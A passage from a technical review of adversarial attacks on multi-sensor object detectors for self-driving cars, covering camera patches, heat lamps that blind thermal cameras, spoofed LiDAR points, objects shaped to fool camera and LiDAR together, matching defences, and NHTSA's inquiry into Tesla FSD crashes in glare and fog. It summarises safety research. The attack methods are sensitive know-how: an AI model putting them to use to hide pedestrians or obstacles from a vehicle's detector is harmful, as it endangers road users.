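The LiDAR made some attacks harder. Creating a false object took a change more than four times as large per pixel as hiding a real one. Park and colleagues attribute this to AVOD relying more on LiDAR data. But they didn't test a camera-only or LiDAR-only detector, so the 94% doesn't show how much the LiDAR helped.

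### Patches on the road and patches on the object

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack on newer and more varied detectors: six that fuse cameras with LiDAR and, for comparison, one that uses only cameras. The attack first locates the parts of the image where each detector is sensitive. An optimiser changes the image to lower the detection scores, with a penalty for every area it changes, so the changes remain only where they lower the scores most.

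For four of the fused detectors, these areas lay mainly on the objects. The other two, separate designs both called BEVFusion, were sensitive across the whole scene, including empty road. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed one kind of patch for the road and another for a chosen object, and simulated how each would look to the car's cameras.

The table's first two columns give published scores on ordinary nuScenes data. The rest come from 375 selected frames, so the mAP values in the two groups are not comparable.

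| Detector | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both sensors | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Object's score, no patch | Object's score, patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
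| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | – | – | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The most striking case is DeepInteraction, whose cameras added only 0.007 to its published mAP, yet a patch that only the cameras could register cut an object's score by 83%. A car that needed only these boxes could do without cameras with almost no loss of accuracy, and would be immune to this attack. A real car also needs cameras for traffic lights and signs, but it could leave their data out of the obstacle detector.

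Fusion gave some protection when an object had a patch on it. The six fused detectors' scores fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only detector. However, TransFusion's score fell by 89%, and the comparison is weak because it includes only one camera-only detector.

Fusion looks worse against the road patch, where BEVFusion-PKU dropped to 0.353, below the camera-only detector's 0.514. The two networks differ in many other ways, so fusion may not be the cause, but the LiDAR clearly did not prevent the drop.

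Cheng and colleagues use a simple example to explain how damage can spread. Suppose each fused feature is a weighted sum of image and LiDAR features. If an attack shifts one image feature by Δ, every fused feature shifts by Δ times its weight on that image feature. Later layers receive only the fused features and can no longer separate out the clean LiDAR part. If the fusion layer gives the disturbed feature zero weight, the attack has no effect.

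A physical test gave similar results. The experimenters photographed people crossing a closed road with and without a patch, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, so the LiDAR never scanned the patch. This is probably a small flaw, because a flat print barely changes an object's shape.

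### Blur in one camera and faults in the radar

Radar shares fewer weaknesses with a camera than LiDAR does, so it might seem the better partner. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two camera-radar object detectors and three networks that estimate depth. They altered one sensor at a time in nuScenes recordings, using eight kinds of camera fault and three kinds of radar fault. The table gives the detectors' mAP under six of these faults, each at its strongest setting.

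| Fault | CRN, clean | CRN, with fault | RADIANT, clean | RADIANT, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.363 | 0.272 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.272 |
| Extra lens in front of the camera | 0.473 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.270 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 70% of radar points missing | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.380 | 0.370 |
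| 50% extra, false radar points | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.380 | 0.372 |

The clean scores differ between the camera tests and the radar tests, and the paper does not explain why, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Heavy blur lowered CRN's score by 25%, while the worst radar fault lowered it by 8%.

Zhou and colleagues call these changes adversarial because an attacker could cause some of them. Earlier work had shown, for example, that sound can disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur its images. But Zhou and colleagues applied standard filters at fixed strengths and did not search for the change that would harm each network most. The changes are therefore corruptions in the terms used here, and an optimised attack could do more damage.

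The experimenters also altered only the front camera, and a nuScenes car has six cameras. This probably explains why six of the eight camera faults, at their strongest settings, reduced each detector to nearly the same score, between 0.353 and 0.358 for CRN and 0.271 or 0.272 for RADIANT. Both detectors had lost about a quarter of their clean scores, and stronger blur did little further harm. Most likely, each had lost nearly everything that depended on the front camera, and the other five cameras supplied the rest. If so, the radar helped very little in the direction that matters most to a moving car. The study has no camera-only or radar-only baseline that could confirm this.

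Zhou and colleagues' explanation for the small effect of radar faults fits this reading. Object detectors of this kind commonly identify candidate objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes false radar points that have no matching object, which protects the detector against a faulty radar, but it also prevents the radar from restoring a car that the blurred camera has missed. Kim and Ghosh's lopsided linear model had the same strength and weakness.

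The depth networks varied much more. The lightest vertical blur raised one network's average error by 251%, which Zhou and colleagues cite as evidence that moderate faults cause severe failures. The average error of another network, RC-PDA, rose by between 37% and 48%.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments give conflicting answers to NIST's open question about models with several kinds of input, partly because some attackers had far more freedom than others.

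Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, let the attacker change each value by up to 16 steps on a 256-step scale, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed only 2 when they trained their detectors to resist attacks on the image. Yang, Lin and colleagues' detector had three inputs from KITTI: a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Its average precision for cars fell from 93.5% on clean data to 14.3% when the attack altered only the colour image, and to 1.6% when it altered only the LiDAR map. Even with two of its three inputs unaltered, the detector was not significantly better than a single-input model under the same attack.

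This is consistent with the benefit that Wang and colleagues found, because their fused detectors also failed under strong enough attacks. A second sensor seems to increase the size of the change that an attacker needs, as the shift calculation predicts.

Results also sound more contradictory than they are because papers use different baselines. Suppose an attack on the image lowers a camera-only detector's score from 80 to 5 and a fused detector's from 85 to 20, while LiDAR alone scores 70. One paper could correctly report that fusion quadruples the score under attack, while another could correctly report that the fused detector loses three-quarters of its score and ends up 50 points below LiDAR alone.

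The design of the network matters as much as the number of sensors. Wang and colleagues too found AVOD very vulnerable to attacks on the camera data, and even more vulnerable to attacks on the LiDAR data. They suggest that AVOD's overhead map of the laser points preserves every small shift in a point, whereas the depth images in their own detectors smooth some of the shifts away. The difference between their YOLOv4 results and the near-total success of Park and colleagues' attacks may therefore come largely from the choice of detector.

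Keeping the fusion method secret would give little protection. In a test on kitchen videos, Yang and colleagues built an attack using one input's feature network, without knowing how the full model combined its three inputs or what the other two contained. Attacking only the pictures cut a standard fused model's accuracy at naming the action's verb from 59.0% to 1.3%. However, the attack used the victim model's own feature network, which a real attacker might have to guess.

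None of these studies reports how an attack's success changes with the light. Cheng and colleagues chose frames from different times of day but combined them in their scores. Whether dark camera images make a fused detector easier to attack can therefore only be predicted from theory, and the prediction depends on whether the detector gives the camera less weight at night.

### Adversarial training with two sensors

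Adversarial training usually makes a single-sensor classifier more resistant to the attacks it trained on. Wang and colleagues found that it could have the opposite effect on a model with two sensors. The table shows their early-fusion detector's clean mAP on Waymo and KITTI after several kinds of training.

| Attack used in training | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Whole image | 0.200 | 0.411 |
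| Whole LiDAR scan | 0.301 | 0.398 |
| LiDAR points on cars only | 0.338 | 0.412 |

On the Waymo data, the fused detector trained against whole-image attacks scored lower on clean data than the LiDAR-only version did without this training. The training also made the fused detector less robust to image attacks, except those so strong that every version failed. The trained detectors became overly conservative and sometimes drew a huge box around the car and much of its surroundings.

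The fall to 0.200 is probably not typical. The same training lowered the fused detector's clean score by 45% on Waymo but only 14% on KITTI, where the networks started from weights already trained on Waymo. The camera-only detector lost more on KITTI, 22%. Wang and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as highly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Training the detector against attacks on one sensor also tended to make it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The effect was large when the training attacks covered the whole image and the test attacks altered the LiDAR data. A plausible cause is that the network learns to rely less on the camera and more on the LiDAR, which makes attacks on the LiDAR more effective.

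Training against attacks on both sensors at once avoided the worst of this and made early fusion slightly more robust to attacks on the whole image or the whole scan. Mid-level fusion still did worse than before against image attacks, and every jointly trained detector did worse against LiDAR attacks confined to cars. Limiting the training attacks to the cars' bounding boxes nearly always worked better than letting them cover the whole image or scan, even when the test attack did so.

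Park and colleagues compared several kinds of training on AVOD, again with attacks on the image alone:

| Training | Vehicles hidden | False vehicles created |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 89% |
| On corrupted images, such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| On the worst single-sensor noise (Kim and Ghosh) | 87% | 81% |
| The same, with Kim and Ghosh's mixing layer | 80% | 39% |
| On attacked images | 63% | 51% |

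Training on bad weather did almost nothing to stop the attacks. The image attack still hid four out of five vehicles from a model trained with the best version of Kim and Ghosh's method, which had worked well against noise. Adversarial training helped most, but the attacker could still hide most vehicles. Both adversarial training and Kim and Ghosh's methods also lowered precision on clean data.

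### Finding the altered sensor

Another approach is to leave the feature networks unchanged and try to identify the sensor that an attacker has altered. Yang and colleagues add a small network that compares the features from all three inputs. It outputs the probability that each input is inconsistent with the other two, and the probability that all three are clean. The fusion layer contains four small networks, one that combines all three inputs and three that each leave out a different input. The final features are the sum of these networks' outputs, weighted by the corresponding probabilities. If the comparison network gives a 95% probability that the colour image is wrong, the combination that leaves it out gets 95% of the weight.

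The added parts are trained on attacks against the complete system, including the defence. On KITTI, only about 3% of the system's parameters are trained. The attacker also had full knowledge of the defence in the tests. The table gives average precision for cars. Its last column shows the results of detectors trained without the attacked input, which is what a perfect choice of sensors would achieve.

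| Input altered | Ordinary fusion | With the defence | Altered input left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Colour image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| LiDAR depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Stereo depth map | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

The defence recovers most of the performance lost to the attack but lowers performance on clean data by about 3 points. It depends on correct identification by the comparison network. When the experimenters replaced that network's answers with random ones, precision under the image attack was only 17.9%.

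On KITTI, the comparison network correctly identified the altered input at least 93% of the time, because the three inputs contain much of the same information. The pictures, motion and sound in the kitchen videos have less in common. On those videos, the network detected attacks on the pictures 73% of the time and wrongly flagged a third of the clean examples as attacked.

Like voting, the method needs at least three inputs. KITTI's three are not fully independent, because the colour image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras. The attacks altered one of these files and left the other clean, but a real patch or a low sun could disturb both at once. The system might then discard the LiDAR, its only good sensor, because it disagreed with the other two inputs. Yang and colleagues list physical attacks and attacks on several inputs as future work.

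Zhou and colleagues propose using earlier frames to decide which sensor to trust when a car has only a camera and a radar and the two disagree. The system would predict the present scene from those frames and the car's own motion, then distrust whichever sensor departs further from the prediction. They have not built or tested this. It might catch a sudden fault, such as a stabiliser that starts to shake. But a patch that has been in view since the car turned into the street would also have affected the earlier frames, so the prediction could contain the same error.

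### What a certificate covers

Attackers have broken many defences that did well in their first tests. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's output.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defends against an attacker who can change a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels in a camera image and in a depth image. The classifier draws a small random sample of pixels from each image, classifies those pixels, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the samples that include them.

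Let ρ be the chance that a random sample avoids every altered pixel in both images. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer cannot change if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − ρ)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of samples that vote for the winning class and the runner-up. The attack can take at most 1 − ρ away from the winner and give at most 1 − ρ to the runner-up, hence the factor of 2. The shares are themselves estimates from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

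Suppose each image has 100,000 pixels, the classifier samples 100 from each, and the attacker may change any 100 pixels in each. A sample from one image avoids the altered pixels with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The probability that the samples from both images avoid them, ρ, is 0.905² = 0.819, and the winning label then needs a lead of 36 percentage points. If 70% of the samples vote for "pedestrian" and 30% for "bin", the lead is 40 points and the attack can't change the answer. This certificate covers attacks on both sensors at once, so it also covers an attack on only one.

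A patch that covers 1% of the camera image changes 1,000 pixels and lowers ρ to 0.37, even if the other image is clean. No certificate is possible, because the winner would need a lead of more than 100 points. Sampling only 20 pixels would bring the required lead back to 36 points, but the classifier would have to recognise a pedestrian from 20 pixels of the camera image. Such small samples would presumably be even less useful in a dark, noisy picture. *MMCert* reports better guarantees than a method designed for single inputs, in tests on road images and on recognising emotions in videos.

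*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies a detector against an attacker who rotates the car ahead or changes its distance, which alters both the camera image and the LiDAR scan. It adds random noise to both inputs many times and takes the median of the detector's outputs. Each sensor has its own set of noise levels because one set would not suit both pixels and laser points.

To cover every angle in a range, the method tests a grid of angles and bounds how far the data can change between neighbouring points on the grid. If the image can change by at most M₁ and the scan by at most M₂, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, the combined change is

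√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)

If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the combined change is 0.5. The certificate then uses about the 31st percentile of confidence, Φ(−0.5), instead of the median. If this confidence is above the detection threshold at every grid angle, the system will detect the car at every angle in between. The bound on changes between grid points relies on an assumption that Huang and colleagues tested by experiment but did not prove.

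In a driving simulator, the best result was certified detection of the car in 100% of cases under rotation, 25 percentage points more than with a single sensor. Fusion also improved the guaranteed overlap between the predicted and true boxes, although the paper gives its largest certified gain as 48% in one place and 53% in another. These figures are evidence that fusion helps with a car at an unusual angle, but they don't test it against a printed patch, which can fool a detector without moving the car. A bright lamp aimed at the lens falls outside both certificates, because it changes far too many pixels for *MMCert* and doesn't move the car ahead, which is the kind of change the other certificate covers.

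## Attacks on the added sensor or on several sensors at once

A thermal camera can protect a car when darkness or glare spoils its ordinary camera's images, but it also gives an attacker another target. In the earlier example on a dark street, the thermal camera was the weaker point of the fused system. Experiments on thermal cameras and LiDAR show that altering the added sensor's data alone can change a decision, and other experiments have used one object to mislead two sensors at once.

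### Heat sources and thermal cameras

In *The Heat is On* (NDSS security symposium, 2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three thermal cameras suitable for cars and drones, using a $20 heat lamp whose radiation people cannot see. They assumed an attacker who knows how the camera processes its images but has no access to the camera or the object detector. They found weaknesses at three stages between the lens and the detector.

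Equalisation converts the thermal camera's finely graded readings to the 256 grey levels that detectors normally use. It usually gives more levels to the most common temperatures, but in scenes with a wide range of temperatures it can space the levels evenly from the coldest point to the hottest. Suppose the background reads 7,000, a pedestrian 7,300 and the hottest object 7,500, which makes the pedestrian 153 grey levels brighter than the background. If a heat source reading 12,000 enters the scene, the difference shrinks to 15 levels and the detector may miss the pedestrian. In the laboratory, a heat lamp lowered a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91%.

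Calibration, the second weak stage, corrects for slow drift in each pixel. If a hot object stays in one part of the picture, the software counts some of its heat as drift. It keeps subtracting that amount after the object has gone, which leaves a dark mark until a later calibration. The third weakness is in the lens, where reflections can produce a ghost image in the shape of the heat source. Detectors reported pedestrians where there were only marks or ghost images. The sun or a hot exhaust pipe can disturb these stages even without an attacker.

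To test fusion, Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the measured effects to thermal images from a driving dataset and left the matching colour images unchanged. One fused detector was a version of Faster R-CNN that stacks the colour and thermal images. The other, DAMSDet, extracts features from each image and selects the most useful ones for each object. Without an attack, both had a pedestrian mAP of at least 0.94. The equalisation attack lowered it by 0.80 for Faster R-CNN and by 0.31 for DAMSDet. The abstract gives a single figure for fusion models, a 45% drop, which does not show this difference.

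DAMSDet probably coped better because it could choose colour features when the thermal ones became faint. But the bright ghost images made it report a false pedestrian in up to 98.0% of cases, compared with 91.1% for Faster R-CNN. Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain that DAMSDet favours thermal features on the assumption that colour images fail in poor light. Selecting strong features therefore helps when a sensor loses its signal, but can make the detector easier to fool when an attacker adds a false signal. The calibration marks, which are darker than their surroundings, were less effective against fusion and succeeded in at most 56.4% and 69.7% of cases on the two detectors.

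Faster R-CNN's remaining pedestrian score of roughly 0.14 suggests that it would have done better without its thermal input, but these results include no colour-only detector tested on the same images to confirm this.

The experimenters also mounted the cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h. These tests used three detectors that received only thermal images:

| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
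|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

The 100% result for the Boson needs some caution because, in at least some of the outdoor tests, the experimenters set the camera to stretch its grey levels evenly. At two typical settings, 19% and 32% of the images in the driving dataset would have triggered this behaviour without intervention, so the attack may work very well in some scenes and poorly in others. Ghost images were also much less reliable in motion. At 2.5 km/h, they produced false pedestrians 76% of the time on one detector and 24% and 28% on the other two.

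### Why the thermal camera matters more at night

Darkness can make the fused decision depend on the thermal camera, even though that camera works no worse in the dark. In the earlier example, an average pedestrian in daylight gives a camera reading of 2 and a thermal reading of 1.25. With the best daylight weights of 4 and 2.5, the sum is 11.1, so an attacker must lower the thermal reading by 4.45 to overturn the decision. After dark, the camera reading is 0.5 and its best weight is 1, so the sum is 3.6 and lowering the thermal reading by 1.45 is enough.

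Suppose a heat source makes the pedestrian look as cool as an average bin, which changes the thermal reading from 1.25 to −1.25. By day the sum is 8 − 3.1 = 4.9, and the classifier still outputs "pedestrian". At night the sum is 0.5 − 3.1 = −2.6, and the classifier outputs "bin". Reliability weighting does not prevent this. Lowering the weight of a dark camera is the right response to darkness, but it makes an attack on the thermal camera more effective.

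The outdoor tests support the idea that any difference at night would come from the fusion. With thermal images alone, the equalisation attack worked about equally well by day and at night. The calibration attack needed a longer exposure by day, when the surroundings were warmer. The study doesn't give separate fusion results for day and night, so the size of the effect in a real network is unknown. Pairing the same altered thermal images with bright and dark colour images would measure this effect.

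### Repairs inside the thermal camera

The equalisation attack hides a pedestrian from the detector but leaves some evidence in the camera's original readings. In the example with the hot object, the raw difference between pedestrian and background is still 300, and the conversion to 256 levels loses only differences smaller than about 20. Software that works on the original readings can therefore recover much of what the detector misses, which would be impossible if the sensor had saturated.

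Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the equalisation step to ignore abrupt spikes caused by very hot objects. With a heat source beside a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN then detected the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. They report that the change cut the loss in mAP from 50% to 4%. It also left images with ordinary heat sources, such as sunlight, nearly unchanged, with a mean similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Switching to another standard equalisation method would help less, because the attack still hid 66% to 87% of pedestrians with two alternatives, depending on the detector.

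Their calibration repair stops updating a pixel's correction if it has risen continuously for too long. In a test with the Boson, this suppressed the false mark. During five minutes with a pedestrian in view, the repair paused updates for only 3.6 seconds, and the detector still recognised the pedestrian with 92% confidence. This suggests that the repair would interfere little with the image of someone standing still.

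For ghost images, the software finds very hot areas and darkens the places where their reflections should appear. This removed every ghost in the test. It could also darken a real pedestrian standing in one of those places, which should be tested separately. The reported tests of all three repairs used the original attacks, so an attacker who designs a new attack to get around the repairs might do better.

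### False LiDAR points

LiDAR also works in the dark, and a car may rely on it more when the camera image is poor. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid cars from a fused detector by adding false points to the LiDAR data, even though the unaltered camera image still showed the cars.

One attack on MVX-Net, which attaches image features to laser points before it detects objects, added false laser points above cars in recordings from KITTI. It hid 39% of 100 cars with a small number of false points and 99% with ten times as many. Cars almost directly ahead were easier to hide. So were distant cars, probably because they return fewer genuine points.

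MVX-Net's design may explain why it missed the car even though the camera image was clean. Image features enter the network through the laser points, so the network cannot detect a car from the image alone. A late-fusion system with a separate camera detector might still have detected the car. Yang and colleagues did not compare MVX-Net with a LiDAR-only detector under the same attack, so the result doesn't show whether the camera made the attack harder.

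The attack was also simulated rather than tested on a working LiDAR. Its points stay within several physical limits, such as one point per laser beam, and within a narrow angle that earlier work had achieved with real equipment. But the experimenters had full knowledge of the network.

### One object that misleads both sensors

An object's shape affects both its camera image and the laser echoes it returns. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, used this to attack MMF, a detector that projects camera features into three dimensions and combines them with LiDAR features. They simulated an object on the roof of another vehicle and optimised its shape and colours so that the same object would hide every vehicle in a dataset.

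The object always appeared in both sensors' data, but in some tests the optimiser used only the detector's response to the image or only its response to the LiDAR data. The table gives the share of previously detected vehicles that the detector then missed. Xenith is a large collection of daytime driving recordings.

| Detector and object | KITTI | Xenith |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only, object optimised for LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
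| Both sensors, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Both sensors, object optimised for LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Both sensors, object optimised for the camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Both sensors, object optimised for both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding the camera made the detector much more resistant to an object aimed at the LiDAR. That advantage disappeared on KITTI when the object was aimed at both sensors. On Xenith, the fused detector under this joint attack missed nearly twice as many vehicles as the LiDAR-only detector did under an attack on its LiDAR. Tu and colleagues conclude that most of the weakness came from image features. On Xenith, optimising the object for the LiDAR as well as the camera added less than half a percentage point.

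These figures are weak evidence about night driving. An adversarial object that works mainly through the camera should become less effective at night if the network gives dark images less weight, but it might not if the network weights them as heavily as daylight images.

The object also made the detector report vehicles that weren't there, sometimes far away. A laser point far behind the object can lie in almost the same direction as a point on it. If the detector attaches the object's image features to that distant laser point, it can place a vehicle there.

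Adversarial training, combined with a step that removes noise from the image features, reduced the share of hidden Xenith vehicles from 43.2% to 3.6%. Average precision on clean data fell by less than one percentage point. The defence helped less against false vehicles, reducing the share of attacks that produced at least one from 11.8% to only 7.5%. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in matching pixels to laser points, which adversarial training does not correct. They also warn that the defence may not work against other kinds of attack.

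Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed only the shape of small road objects, such as a traffic cone. They attacked models from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and the camera detector YOLOv3. Each LiDAR model was separate from the camera model, with fixed rules to combine their results. An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, which would leave no detections of it for any rule to combine.

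In 100 KITTI scenes for each kind of object, the attack succeeded 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the object and the models. Similarly sized random changes to the cone's shape fooled both models in only 8% of scenes. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100.

Cao and colleagues also tried several defences. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the best image and point-cloud filter, which did not reduce detection of ordinary objects. It succeeded 69% of the time after they retrained YOLOv3 with attacked examples. They note that attackers have defeated image and point-cloud filters like these before by designing attacks with the filters in mind.

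### How much fusion raises the attacker's cost

Fusion can arguably be useful without stopping every attack. An object that fools two sensors has to meet more conditions than a sticker that fools one. It must mislead the camera model, return misleading laser echoes from many distances, and have a surface that a person can make. The low success rate of random shapes suggests that such an object is unlikely to arise by chance.

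An attacker with a copy of the system can search for that shape in software, though, so the extra conditions add more work to designing the object than to each later use. Cao and colleagues found that objects designed for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, but when Tu and colleagues moved their objects between the KITTI and Xenith datasets, the objects hid only 13 to 14% of vehicles. Differences in sensors and image resolution may have caused much of that drop, so keeping a system's sensor data private could still make an attack harder.

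Using a separate attack for each sensor would be harder, because the attacker needs equipment for both and must make the two false signals agree in place and time. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, propose such an attack, which combines infrared light with false LiDAR points. They assume that the attacker can coordinate the two signals within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a larger delay could put a false pedestrian in different places for the two sensors, a problem that a single solid object avoids.

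Khan and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence that such an attack would work on a road. They pasted pictures of real pedestrians into camera images and added matching clusters of LiDAR points. A good fused detector should report a pedestrian when both sensors' data show one. Creating those data from outside the car is the difficult part, and they acknowledge that camera filters, saturation and LiDAR timing could prevent it.

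The fusion rule also affects which attacks must deceive both sensors. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake unnecessarily. If the car brakes only when both report one, deceiving a single sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle, while a false obstacle has to appear in both.

Darkness can make an attack easier again. If the camera cannot detect an unlit object, an attacker who wants to hide it needs to mislead only the LiDAR. If a car relies on a thermal camera at night, attacking it with the heat lamp is easier still, because the attacker needs neither a specially shaped object nor a copy of the detector.

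Radar could supply a third measurement, but a joint attack would still be possible. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical objects interfered with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar together. Of the 48 attack studies they reviewed, seven targeted fusion and 15 included real-world tests. They also observe that papers on single-sensor attacks often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they demonstrate.

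### From recordings to moving vehicles

Success rates near 100% can come from very different kinds of test. The table shows how far each experiment went:

| Attack | Recordings or simulator | Bench or stationary test | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat source (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Thermal and fused detectors | Thermal detectors | Thermal detectors, up to 40 km/h |
| False LiDAR points (Yang and colleagues) | Fused detector | – | – |
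| Rooftop object (Tu and colleagues) | Fused detector | – | – |
| Road object (Cao and colleagues) | Camera and LiDAR, with simulated driving | Camera and LiDAR, in miniature | LiDAR only |
| Infrared light with false LiDAR points (Khan and colleagues) | Fused detector | – | – |

None of these experiments tested an attack on a complete fused system on a moving car. The heat-source study came closest to real driving, but its road tests left out the colour camera, which might still have shown the pedestrian in daylight.

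Cao and colleagues drove a car carrying a LiDAR past a printed object. The LiDAR model detected it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. After losing access to the car, they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road, where both models missed an altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. With an older LiDAR model, which they had not designed the cone to fool, both models missed it at 17 positions, but they also missed an ordinary cone at four of the 20.

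The miniature test placed the cone at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, where the models detected an ordinary cone most reliably. Cao and colleagues give the braking distance at 25 miles per hour as 7 metres. The test therefore confirms that a printed object can go undetected by a real camera and LiDAR, but not that both would miss it while a car still had room to stop.

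## Crash investigations and road-safety tests of vehicles in use

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust since October 2024. The cars were using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to watch the road at all times. These crashes involve real glare, a complete vehicle and a driver who may have to take over, much of which laboratory studies of fusion lack. But there is no matching car with radar in the same glare to compare them with, so they are better evidence of how a camera-only system fails than of how much a second sensor would help.

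### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its first inquiry, a preliminary evaluation, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3 cars, with one alleged injury.

The closing summary of that evaluation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA learned of two from Tesla and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the news media. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and the estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. These figures include all cars equipped with FSD, not just cars found to be faulty.

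In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording seems to limit this finding to the additional crashes, so it may not apply to all nine.

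The investigation covers only some kinds of poor light. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as dust in the air or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear rain, and a change of exposure may deal with light shining into the camera. The nine crashes are therefore evidence about glare, fog and dust, not ordinary night driving.

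### The driver as the second sensor

A fusion system that detects a failing camera can give more weight to its radar or LiDAR. FSD can only hand over to the driver, whose eyes share some of the camera's weaknesses. For example, fog and dust scatter the light that reaches both. A driver who is already watching the road can lower a sun visor against glare.

The warning also has to come early. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second. If the driver takes two seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 111 metres to stop. In fog that hides everything beyond 60 metres, a warning triggered by the obstacle would come too late, so the software has to warn the driver about the fog before any obstacle comes into view.

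In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver and to decide whether to stay engaged, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. These times could show whether the software detected the problem late or detected it in time but delayed the warning.

Tesla created the system that is supposed to detect degraded cameras in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected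 three of the nine crashes had it been installed.

Drivers may also have trusted the system too much. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it could operate in all conditions, in reply to a post with a video that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over when visibility was poor.

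### Choosing when to warn

In its letter, NHTSA names two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks for the classification threshold of each, so the software evidently has its own decision boundary. If the software classifies a washed-out image as usable, FSD keeps relying on that image.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The invented figures below cover 10,000 minutes of driving. The cameras are badly degraded for 100 of those minutes.

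| Threshold | Degraded minutes detected | Degraded minutes missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Medium | 85 | 15 | 99 | 46% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |

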